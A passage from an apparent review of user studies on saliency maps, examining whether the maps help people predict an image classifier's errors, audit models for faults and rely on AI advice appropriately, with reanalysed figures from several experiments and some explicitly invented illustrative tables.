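Fidelity also counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, which may be wrong for someone who audits an AI. If an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, the 2021 figures imply that explanations would help a person predict about 11 more of the 100 errors. She would also wrongly expect an error on about 57 more of the correct answers, or about five for each extra error she caught. That might be worthwhile if the pictures are X-rays. But if the change comes from general doubt, telling her to be more suspicious might achieve the same thing without a map.

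### Random answers

Random answering would pull both sensitivity and specificity towards 50%, and both did move in that direction. So suppose that full explanations made a share $r$ of answers random and left the rest as they were in the control group. Sensitivity would become

$$(1 - r) \times 85.3\% + r \times 50\%$$

For sensitivity to fall to the observed 78.9%, $r$, the share of random answers, has to be 18%. For specificity to rise from 32.5% to the observed 44.0%, $r$ has to be 66%. No single value of $r$ fits both changes. If 18% of answers were random, specificity would have risen by only about 3 points. If 66% were random, sensitivity would have dropped to about 62%.

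The mismatch is larger in 2022, where sensitivity implies 8% random answers and specificity implies 82%. Randomness alone therefore doesn't explain either experiment.

Random answering could still have played a part. Participants with full explanations had five pictures and five maps on the screen, and the sessions averaged about six seconds per trial. If 18% of their answers were random, the other answers would need a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 43%, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 0.86. The 2021 averages therefore fit either people who grew more doubtful without discriminating any better or people who discriminated better but sometimes clicked at random. Two averages cannot distinguish these accounts, so the case for separation has to come from more detailed results.

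### The case for separation

The familiarity test from 2021 is more detailed. The reconstructed effect of familiarity shrank from about 1.4 without maps to about 0.9 with them when the AI was right and about 0.7 when it was wrong. If maps only made people more doubtful, they would lower the log-odds of predicting "the AI is right" by the same amount on every picture, whether of a barn or a terrier, and the effect of familiarity would stay the same.

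Random answers would also shrink the effect of familiarity, so the alternative explanation to test is a mixture of doubt about the AI and randomness. If 10% of answers were random and the log-odds of predicting "right" fell by 0.39 on the rest, sensitivity and specificity would almost exactly match those implied by the map coefficients. Assuming that the average pair was about halfway up the familiarity scale, this mixture would reduce the effect of familiarity to about 1.1 when the AI was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. This reduction is roughly half of the observed change when the AI was right, but less than a quarter when it was wrong. The maps seem to have made people especially willing to expect errors on pictures they found easy.

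This is limited evidence for the account that Yang and colleagues give. People with maps were less inclined to assume that the AI would get a picture right because they found it easy themselves, but it is unclear whether they were better at telling when it was wrong. On fully familiar pairs, maps improved people's judgements of the AI's errors more than they did on average, but they also worsened judgements of its correct answers more. Adding the two effects gives a change in discrimination between −0.13 and +0.06 in log-odds, depending on how familiar the average pair was.

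A person might tell her judgement from the AI's in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, she stops treating her own certainty about the barn as evidence that the AI will say "barn". In the stronger sense, she can also tell which pictures the AI will label differently. The 2021 results give some support to the weaker claim and almost none to the stronger one. Even the weaker separation doesn't require a map that contains information about the AI, because telling her that the AI sometimes fails on things people find easy could have the same effect.

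The best support for the stronger claim comes from the 2022 experiment, because Yang and colleagues analysed it picture by picture. Uniform doubt about the AI should raise fidelity on all 59 of its errors and lower it on all 30 of its correct answers. Fidelity fell on 33 pictures, close to the 30 expected from uniform doubt. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of those 33 the AI had labelled correctly. If it was nearly all of them, doubt would be the simpler explanation.

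However, the maps seem to have affected people's predictions more on some pictures than on others, which is evidence against uniform doubt. Across the 89 pictures, the change in fidelity had a standard deviation of 17 points, or about 15 after removing the difference between the AI's errors and its correct answers. With 41 people in one group and 46 in the other, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. That leaves about 12 points of real variation, far more than a uniform shift in log-odds would cause.

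The comparison formula is meant to explain this variation, but it did only a little better than a uniform 10-point shift, and nobody has tested some rival explanations. A map might cause more doubt when it is diffuse, or when its red patch lies away from the main object, even if the viewer never imagines what she would have drawn for "quill". Her doubt would then vary with the map instead of being uniform, but she would not be working out what the AI had answered.

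### The judgement that the experiments didn't record

Neither experiment asked participants what they thought the pictures showed, which makes it harder to tell whether the maps separate the two judgements. Suppose 44% of people predict that the AI will label the barn photograph "flagpole". They may believe that it shows a barn and expect the AI to get it wrong, or they may believe that "flagpole" is the right label for a picture with a weathervane in it and expect the AI to agree. In the first case they have separated their own judgement from the AI's, and in the second they are projecting, but their answers are identical.

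The correct label is a reasonable stand-in for a participant's own belief about barns, but a doubtful one for terriers. To check whether people and the network find the same categories hard, Yang and colleagues instead estimate the control group's own accuracy from its predictions of the AI. They justify this by saying they had already observed a tendency to project. That may well be right, but an analysis that assumes projection can't also be evidence for it.

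Having only two labels makes the problem worse, because anyone who rejects the correct label automatically predicts the AI's error. If a participant could choose between "barn", "flagpole" and "greenhouse", she would have to predict which error the AI made, as well as suspect that it made one. General doubt would spread her answers over the two wrong labels, while a useful map would shift them towards "flagpole".

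People with examples and maps saw an on-screen reminder about mistakes. If the control group saw the warning only at the beginning, this reminder may also have caused some of the extra doubt.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would ask each person what each picture shows and what the AI will answer. Researchers could then check directly whether she expects the AI to disagree with her and whether it does. They would need four groups, shown either no map, a plain warning, a sham map or a real map. The warning might say that the AI is wrong on one picture in ten, including some that people find easy. The sham map could come from a different picture, so that it looks real but contains no information about the answer.

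The figures below are invented to show what the results might look like.

| | Expects disagreement when the AI agrees with her | Expects disagreement when the AI disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 15% | 30% |
| Real map, if maps only raise doubt | 25% | 43% |
| Real map, if maps tell her about the AI | 15% | 45% |

In the second row, she expects more disagreement everywhere and is no better at telling where it will occur. If that is how maps work, the warning and the sham maps should produce about the same numbers as the real maps. In the third row, she expects more disagreement only where it occurs, and neither the warning nor the sham maps should match that result.

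Swapping the map would be an even clearer test. The program can compute a map for either label, so researchers could show some people the map for "barn" even though the AI had answered "flagpole". General doubt about the AI should be about the same with either map. If the 2022 theory is right that people compare the map with what they would have drawn, the swapped map should move them back towards "barn".

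The AI should also be right about as often as the systems people actually use, and participants should earn money for correct predictions. In 2021, participants received a flat payment, so they lost no money by doubting the AI needlessly.

Several experiments have used parts of this design, though mostly without saliency maps.

| Study | Own answer and prediction of the AI on the same items | How often the AI failed | Reward for good judgement |
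|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | No | 67% | No |
| He and colleagues | Yes | No right answers | Yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | No | 10%, 30% or 50% | Yes |
| Han, Balepur and colleagues | No | 69% | Yes |

He and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirement because they recorded people's own economic choices as well as their predictions for the chatbot. Their results also show why it would help to add a group that predicts other people. On one gamble, a person's own choice was about as strongly related to her prediction for the AI (slope 0.37) as to her prediction for humans (0.33). On a decision about giving money away, her choice was less strongly related to her prediction for the AI (0.35) than to her prediction for humans (0.55). How an AI compares with a person therefore seems to depend on the question, so a result about barns may not hold for X-rays.

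*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* asked people to estimate their own performance and that of other people and AI agents. Researchers can use these estimates to compare how someone rates herself and the AI, but only over a set of questions. She could know that the AI gets nine questions in twelve right without knowing which three it will miss. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, proposed measuring how hard each item seems for the person and for the AI under the same conditions. They noted that earlier research had estimated the two separately.

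Anthis and colleagues varied the AI's error rate and preregistered their hypotheses, including that failures on easy tasks would put people off more because they are more surprising. Such surprise matters for the familiarity test because a single striking failure on an easy picture might make people doubt the AI on easy pictures generally.

Incentives are the main strength of *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026). Its 45 participants saw machine translations of spoken French and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A program then used the passage to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence sent, and a wrong answer lost 6. Someone who distrusted every translation and sent every sentence earned nothing.

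People with fluent or intermediate French got better at this over the 16 passages. Those with only basic French tended to send increasingly more sentences to avoid the penalty, and moved further from the best possible score. They had become more doubtful without learning where the errors were. One group also saw the translation's errors highlighted. According to Han and colleagues, this made participants more accurate but encouraged them to rely on the highlights, and they learned less about the system. These comparisons are tentative because each explanation group had only 15 people.

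The translations led to wrong answers on 11 of the 16 passages, so this experiment also used a system that mostly fails. That choice is practical because an AI that is right 90% of the time makes only 15 errors in a session of 150 pictures, and a researcher who wants each person to see 100 errors needs 1,000 pictures. It would be more feasible to recruit more people, show each of them fewer errors, and set the error rate at 10% for some groups and higher for others. Comparing the groups would also show whether people doubt the AI less when it is right more often.

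## Other experiments in which people predict or audit an AI

Müller collected 68 user studies of saliency maps published between 2016 and 2024. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 70% a null effect and 30% a negative effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results. The 2021 experiment with the barn, for example, found that maps helped people predict the AI's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers.

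### Why counting studies is weak evidence

The percentages correspond to 26 studies with a benefit, 33 with a null effect and 14 with a loss. A study counts the same whether its effect was large or tiny, and one that found a clear overall benefit but a loss in a single condition counts once as a benefit and once as a loss. Müller warns against reading much into the totals. She set no minimum standard of quality, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed. Some null effects may therefore come from studies too small to detect a difference, and some benefits are only improvements on random guessing.

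The review's comparison of tasks is more useful. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right. Müller finds this plausible because in an AI-focused task the map is supposed to reveal errors, and in an image-focused task it is supposed to direct people to the features that identify the object.

The evidence for the AI-focused half of this pattern is weaker than it seems. Müller cites four main publications for it, but two come from Yang and colleagues' own group and one is an interview study. She cites another four in which maps did not help people deal with the AI's errors. General doubt about the AI would also produce this pattern.

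The distinction between the two kinds of task is also unclear. In two publications, people learned from maps to predict how an AI would label similar leaves. Müller classes these experiments as AI-focused in her table, but in her text she also uses them as evidence about image-focused tasks. The individual experiments are more informative than the totals.

### Learning from maps of other pictures

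In the barn and toaster experiments, the map was made from the picture that participants were judging. Making such a map requires running the AI on that picture, so anyone who has the map could usually look up the AI's answer too. Maps would be more useful to an auditor if she could learn something from them that applied to new pictures.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported one that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the picture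 they had to judge. Participants earned £8 plus 50p for every correct prediction.

People shown saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is less than one picture out of 14 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Bar charts of the network's scores for each label made no significant difference.

Maps had a much larger effect on what people thought the network was using. When people with maps were asked which features it was sensitive to, 84% of the features they mentioned were things a map can mark, such as the legs or outline of a horse. The figure was 55% among people without maps, who talked more about the background and colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that maps helped participants notice specific features. But the count included any feature that a map could have marked, whether or not it had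 influenced the network. Maps also can't mark properties of the whole picture, such as poor contrast, so the maps may have drawn attention away from things that mattered.

The paper says little about whether maps helped more with the network's errors, but readers can work it out from its figures. It gives everyone's average success for each type of result, and its conclusion gives a second set of figures for errors, which seem to cover only the people with maps. These figures match whole numbers of answers from 32 people, half the sample. Subtracting them from the totals gives the following table.

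| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network found the animal (6 pictures) | 79% | 80% |
| Network missed the animal (4 pictures) | 30% | 44% |
| Network reported an animal that wasn't there (4 pictures) | 45% | 49% |
| All 14 pictures | 55.1% | 60.7% |

If this reconstruction is right, maps helped people predict errors without making them worse at predicting correct results, which general doubt would not do. Discrimination, the $d'$ used earlier to separate knowledge of the AI from doubt, rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, close to the rise in the 2022 experiment. This gives some support to the view that maps can teach people something about an AI. But the AI got only eight of the pictures wrong, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of result.

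The largest gain was for missed animals, which is also odd because their maps in the examples usually highlighted very little, and the researchers considered them almost useless. Perhaps people learned from the other maps that the network relied on legs or an outline, and then noticed that these were hard to see in the picture they were judging.

### Working out which mistake the AI made

When there are only two labels to choose from, people can identify an AI's mistake without effort. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) made identifying the mistake the whole task. They showed people a picture with its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to choose the algorithm's answer from five labels. They drew the other four labels at random from ImageNet's thousand categories.

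Participants in this task already know that the AI disagrees with the correct label, so belief projection can't do much harm. Saliency maps still made people worse at choosing among the wrong labels, although they should help with that choice if they show what an AI has responded to.

In one experiment by Shen and Huang, people chose correctly 81% of the time without saliency maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different pictures, and the mix of errors seems to account for about 2 of the 8 percentage points. A second experiment used the same 200 pictures for two separate groups. Accuracy was 73% among the 63 people who saw no maps and 63% among the 42 who saw them. Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by probable cause.

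| Probable cause of the error | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The two categories look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on the scene or background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The dataset's own label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All pictures | 200 | 73% | 63% |

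The look-alike categories account for nearly all of the overall loss. Without maps, errors in these categories were the easiest to identify, because the label of a similar object usually stands out among four random labels. The small gains in the top two rows were not statistically significant.

The maps may have made the task harder. Participants saw five at once, made with three different methods, and three of the five blacked out between 50% and 80% of the picture. Someone trying to judge what the whole object resembles may do better without the maps. The experiment therefore shows that this display was harmful, but not that a single clear map would be.

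Müller describes three experiments from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel, Cadène and Serre, 2022). People predicted an AI's answers in all three, but the kind of error varied. Saliency maps helped people predict the answers of an AI that relied on a biased feature and learn how an AI told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help people predict which of two similar fox species an AI would name when it often confused them. The maps became less useful as the features that separated the two categories became more alike.

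In these experiments, unlike Yang and colleagues', some participants saw sham maps as a control. These marked the regions that stand out in a picture, regardless of what the AI had used. People predicted the AI less well with sham maps than with no maps, so the benefit of real maps can't have come just from highlighting part of the picture. This counts against the idea that any map would help by making people more doubtful, at least for the biased AI and the leaves.

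### Where a map can separate the two judgements

The fox experiment suggests that a saliency map can help a person separate the AI's judgement from her own only if the two rest on visibly different parts of the picture. If the map marks the fox's head, she can see that the AI used the same region she would, but not that it drew the wrong conclusion from the shape of the ears. With the barn, the map marks a weathervane she would have ignored, so she can see that the AI's judgement rests on something hers does not.

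When a person and an AI rely on the same part of a picture, a map may even strengthen projection. Müller reports a 2021 finding by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues about an AI that answered questions about pictures. People expected it to be correct when its map marked relevant regions. This fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people compare the map with one they would have drawn themselves. A map centred on the fox could therefore reassure someone that the AI will name the right species.

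Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, provide some support for this limit. According to Müller, maps helped people detect an AI's errors more on natural adversarial images, which tend to fool classifiers, than on other pictures it had misclassified. Maps made people's predictions worse for ordinary pictures the AI had classified correctly. If natural adversarial images fool a network because of something people would ignore, its maps for them should look strange more often. But the maps could also just give people more reason for doubt.

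A visible difference isn't enough, however. Müller argues that maps help people understand errors caused by misleading backgrounds but not errors caused by similar-looking categories. In Shen and Huang's experiments, maps made both kinds of error harder to identify. In one example, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain", although it contained no curtain. Anyone who sees the whole room can guess why, but a display that covers most of it may make this harder. The result is uncertain because there were only 18 pictures of this kind, but it is a reason not to assume that a map of the background will always help.

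### When seeing the AI's answers is enough

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, compared saliency maps with a simpler way of learning about an AI, looking at what it gets right and wrong. Their AI, Yolo-v5s, is an object detector, so it draws boxes around things in a picture and names them. It had to find cars, buses and trucks in driving scenes.

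The 68 participants first marked the vehicles themselves, then did two prediction tasks. In one, they clicked on the vehicles they thought the AI would detect and on anything else they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In the other, they saw a vehicle the AI had detected, now partly covered by a patch of noise, and judged whether the noise would change the result.

After these tasks, participants trained on 32 more scenes. Coloured boxes showed which vehicles the AI had found, which it had missed, and where it had reported a vehicle that wasn't there. Half the participants could also switch to a saliency map. Everyone then repeated the prediction tasks with new pictures.

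Training made people better at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the AI's result. They also correctly predicted more of the AI's false alarms, but this may be because they marked more false alarms overall and the score didn't penalise wrong guesses. They got no better at telling which vehicles the AI would find and which it would miss. None of these results depended on whether people had seen saliency maps. With 34 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the maps, but there was no sign of one.

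Because participants had done the task themselves, the researchers could measure projection more directly than Yang and colleagues did. For each picture, they compared a participant's own performance with the participant's prediction of the AI's. They measured performance by recall, the share of vehicles found, and precision, the share of marked objects that were vehicles. After training, participants' predictions for the AI became less similar to their own performance on both measures, but not more similar to the AI's actual performance.

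People therefore stopped expecting the AI to perform as they did, but they didn't learn how it actually performed. This is the weaker kind of separation discussed earlier, and seeing a few dozen examples of the AI's results produced it without any maps. Part of the change may have come from seeing the AI report vehicles that weren't there, which led participants to expect more false alarms and predict lower precision.

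Qi and colleagues propose that the saliency maps added nothing because people already looked at the regions the AI used. They made heat maps of people's eye movements during the prediction tasks, then deleted the regions people had looked at most from the pictures. This lowered the AI's confidence about as much as deleting the regions marked by the saliency maps, and the two sets of results were strongly correlated across pictures (0.79 when people were predicting what the AI would detect).

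This explanation is plausible, since the most useful part of an image for detecting a car is usually the car itself. But boxes already marked the vehicles in these tasks and may have drawn people's eyes to the right places. The correlation could also arise because the AI can easily stop detecting some vehicles when part of the image is deleted. If a car is small and the AI barely detects it, deleting almost any part will lower the AI's confidence, whether that part was selected using a person's gaze or by a program.

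The result also depends on what the control group saw. Yang and colleagues' control groups never learned how the AI had labelled anything, so a map was their only evidence about the AI. Qi and colleagues' control group saw the AI's results on all 32 training pictures. The table compares the four designs.

| Experiment | What people without maps had to go on | Effect of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 and 2022 | In the simplest groups, only the picture | Better predictions of errors; worse or similar predictions of correct answers |
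| Alqaraawi and colleagues | The AI's results on 12 similar pictures | 55% to 61% correct |
| Shen and Huang | The correct label, and the fact that the AI was wrong | 73% to 63% correct |
| Qi and colleagues | The AI's results on 32 pictures | No detectable difference |

Most people who work with an AI see its answers, so the last three designs are closer to ordinary use. Maps helped slightly in the first, did clear harm in the second and had no effect in the third. The gain that Yang and colleagues measured may be partly due to their participants knowing little else about the AI. This would be easy to check by showing the control group a dozen of the AI's past answers before testing them on the barn.

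### Looking for faults in a model

An auditor wants to know whether the AI relies on something it shouldn't. She doesn't need to predict each answer, because she can see the answers and usually has the correct labels. Müller finds the most consistent evidence for saliency maps in auditing tasks of this kind.

In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants judged the classifier before and after seeing explanations of its predictions, and trusted it less afterwards, as the researchers had intended. The classifier's reliance on snow was easy to recognize as a fault in this case, because snow is a large region of the picture and nobody thinks it makes an animal a wolf.

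In experiments published in 2020 and 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to make a more realistic decision, whether to recommend a model for sale. According to Müller, maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one. This is better evidence than a fall in trust alone, since people who had only become suspicious would have rejected both. However, participants with maps still didn't fully reject the biased models, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps were of limited value.

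The type of fault mattered too. Maps helped when a model relied on a misleading feature such as the background, but not when the training labels were wrong, when the researchers had reset some of the model's weights, or when the pictures were unlike those it had learned from. In these cases, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the labels the model gave. A model trained on wrong labels may still use the right part of the picture, in which case its map won't reveal the fault.

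Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) asked people whether an AI had relied on a flaw in its data. Müller reports that saliency maps helped people see when it had, but were less useful for seeing when it hadn't. People did better than chance with Grad-CAM but not with Integrated Gradients, another popular method. Maps may therefore be less reliable for clearing a model of suspicion than for finding possible faults to investigate.

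### How professional developers use maps

Müller describes two studies of people who build image classifiers, by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) and Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023). Developers said they used saliency maps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on, to spot unreasonable ones, and to find out why a model failed on new pictures. They could also use maps to find a fault in a model that was still giving the right answers. Looking only at errors can miss such a fault, because a model that recognises wolves by the snow around them will do well until someone shows it a wolf on grass.

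In the interviews, Balayn and colleagues also found that developers were prone to confirmation bias. After seeing an apparent fault in a few examples, they tended to stop looking for other faults. They also tended to assume that a region was a good guide if the model had used it in a correct answer, and a bad guide if the model had used it in a wrong one. Neither assumption is justified. For example, a model can correctly identify a wolf from the snow behind it, even though snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

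A developer who sees three barns that the AI has labelled "flagpole", all with the weathervane marked in red, may conclude that weathervanes cause the error. To test this, she should also look at correctly labelled barns with weathervanes and mislabelled barns without them. A better test is to paint out the weathervane and run the AI again. The map can suggest what to paint out, but the AI's new answer is stronger evidence than the map.

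This mistake resembles projection, although developers know that the AI can disagree with them. A developer explains the region the map marks with her own idea of what went wrong, and she may then treat the map as confirmation of that idea.

Sun and colleagues' participants reported that maps took a lot of effort to use and that their meaning was often unclear. Even when a map revealed a problem, the developers did not always know whether it affected the whole dataset or what to do about it. In a second study, participants did the work instead of describing it, and maps helped them build models that relied less on misleading context. In both studies, developers also benefited from summaries of a model's behaviour across many pictures, which can help show how common a fault is in a way that a map of one picture can't.

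Interviews are good for finding out how people work, but they can't show how many faults the developers would have found without maps. The experiments with models for sale come closer to measuring that, though most research with maps has used laypeople instead of professionals. Only 6% of the studies in Müller's review had AI experts as participants.

### Newer comparisons of maps and models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared different maps or different models, rather than maps with no maps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology estimated how accurate an image classifier was. Each person saw one of three kinds of map: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which marks whole segments of a picture.

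The three kinds of map did equally well on trust and satisfaction, but people were best at judging the classifier when they used Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation had the best results on automated tests of quality. Its crisp outlines had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, which casts some doubt on those tests. Some of the automated scores were related to how well people understood the classifier, but often in the opposite direction from the one expected. A developer who wants to help people judge an AI therefore can't choose a map by these scores or by asking people which one they like.

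Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so even if Grad-CAM was better than the other two methods, it may have been no better than having no map. Estimating the classifier's accuracy is also a fairly coarse second-order judgement, since it doesn't require knowing which pictures the classifier will get wrong.

Most of the older evidence also concerns old networks. Three quarters of the studies in Müller's review used ResNet, VGG or Inception, which predate the vision transformers that many image systems now build on. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 377 participants to test how well people could understand six of these newer models. Two of the models had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections without such labels and then adapt to many tasks.

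The experiment tested people's understanding of single features, which are patterns a model responds to, rather than of the model's final answers. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it responded, and an artificial picture designed to activate it as much as possible. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

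| Model | How it learned | Clicking score | Average confidence when describing (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71 | 3.68 |

People scored well above chance on every model, so examples with heat maps may well teach them where a feature will respond. Since everyone saw the heat maps, it isn't clear how much of their success came from the maps rather than the pictures. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled pictures. The gap didn't track how well the models performed on other tasks, so greater ability alone doesn't explain it.

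People were most confident about DINOv2, even though its features were the hardest to locate. So people can feel that they understand what a model responds to when they don't. People best understood the features that responded to small, well-defined areas, which fits the idea that maps are most useful when a feature's location makes its meaning obvious.

Colin and colleagues also found a problem with tests that offer two options. In an older type of experiment, people look at example pictures for a feature and decide which of two new pictures also activates it. The researchers replaced the most informative examples with pictures almost unrelated to the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 54% for an older transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong option. Yang and colleagues' experiments also offered two options, so their participants may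 have found ways to choose between "barn" and "flagpole" that had little to do with understanding the AI.

### Maps that compare two labels

A contrastive saliency map would mark the parts of the image that led the AI to choose "flagpole" over "barn", which an ordinary map doesn't show. For example, the sky might raise the probability of both labels. An ordinary map for "flagpole" could then mark the sky, but a contrastive map should leave it out.

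Elisha and colleagues propose a way to test whether a contrastive map is faithful. A program blacks out the regions that the map ranks highest, starting with the top 10% of the picture and continuing in steps of 10 until it has removed 90%. At each step, it measures the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. For a map that explains "flagpole and not barn", the score is

$$\text{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[\,f_{\text{barn}}(x_\alpha) - f_{\text{flagpole}}(x_\alpha)\,\right]$$

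where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without the top-ranked share $\alpha$, and $f$ is the AI's probability for a label. AUC stands for the area under the curve, which here works much like an average over the steps. A high score means that removing the marked regions turned the AI away from "flagpole" and towards "barn".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI starts with a probability of 0.6 for "flagpole" and 0.3 for "barn", so the difference, barn minus flagpole, is −0.3. If one map ranks the weathervane highest and removing it changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.7, the difference rises to +0.6. If a second map ranks the sky highest and removing it lowers both probabilities by 0.1, the difference stays at −0.3. An ordinary deletion test would give the second map some credit because the probability of "flagpole" fell.

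Elisha and colleagues applied their tests to ten methods, four types of network and three datasets. They tested the maps' faithfulness, not what people learn from them. Contrastive maps are also hard to use in a prediction experiment, because anyone who knows that a map explains "flagpole and not barn" already knows the AI's answer. They seem better suited to auditing, where people know the answer and try to work out what caused it.

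Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) came close to such a comparison when they showed people a picture with four possible labels and a separate map for each. Müller reports that people chose among the labels better than chance, but the maps didn't help them tell the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. She suggests this was because the maps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost identical. A contrastive method could make the maps differ more by removing the regions they have in common.

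A contrastive map would probably help less with the foxes. If the AI distinguishes two species by the shape of their ears, the map should mark the ears, which is useful, but the person still can't see what the AI has detected in their shape. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) tried to show this by combining maps with example pictures of what the AI had detected in the marked regions. According to Müller, the combination helped people more than maps alone when an AI was biased or when they were learning to tell leaves apart, but it didn't help them predict which fox the AI would name.

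## Whether saliency maps lead people to rely on AI when they should

Someone who works with an AI usually has to decide whether to take its advice, which is a different task from predicting it. The hope that saliency maps help with this decision too rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Without a map, a person expects the AI to judge as she would.
2. A map can show her that the AI's answer rests on something else in the picture.
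3. From this she can work out whether the answer is likely to be right.
4. She then follows the AI when it is right and keeps her own answer when it is wrong.

The third step is the weakest. Someone who reads "flagpole" under a picture of a barn can already see that the AI disagrees with her. She still has to judge whether the label is correct, which requires knowing about barns and flagpoles. So a map could make her much better at predicting the AI without making her any better at using its advice.

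Predicting where an AI will fail matters more when people have to decide whether to use it before they see any of its answers. Someone with 10,000 photographs to label may want to give the AI the ones it handles well and label the rest herself. Making a saliency map of a photograph requires running the AI on it, so she would have to learn where the AI tends to fail from maps of other photographs. When Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this kind of learning, the maps improved people's predictions by less than one picture in 14.

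### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from prediction tasks carry over to decisions. The study used photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation.

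One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Each person who received explanations saw both types, one after the other.

| Correct answers | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding, AI right | 78% | 81% |
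| Deciding, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two forms of explanation seemed equally good in the prediction experiment, but people who had to decide for themselves resisted wrong recommendations much better with the similar plates. Most people in the decision experiment trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, even though they made more errors with them.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict the AI from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small third study gives this some support. Eleven people thought aloud while deciding, which presumably made them look at the explanations more closely, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction experiment.

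Neither form of explanation was a saliency map, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each form. The results also don't rule out that predicting the AI and making good decisions sometimes go together. Taken together, the two forms of explanation raised the accuracy of decisions from 68% to 74%. Still, the finding makes it harder to draw conclusions about reliance from the 2021 and 2022 experiments on saliency maps, because their participants had to predict the AI and had little besides the map to go on.

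### Two measures of reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. The researchers compute two scores from the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

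- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which she switches to the correct answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which she keeps her correct answer, out of those where she was first right and the AI was wrong.

The table applies these scores to 100 invented cases with two possible labels. The last three columns give the number of correct final answers.

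| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | No map | Map that only persuades | Map that informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **77** | **80** | **83** |
| RAIR | | | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| RSR | | | 75% | 50% | 75% |

With the AI's advice but no map, she gets 77 cases right, compared with 68 on her own. The persuasive map raises this to 80 because she switches to the AI's answer more often, and the AI is right in most of their disagreements. She is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she could also have scored 80 by copying the AI every time. Only the informative map helps her score higher than both she and the AI do alone, which is the standard Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance.

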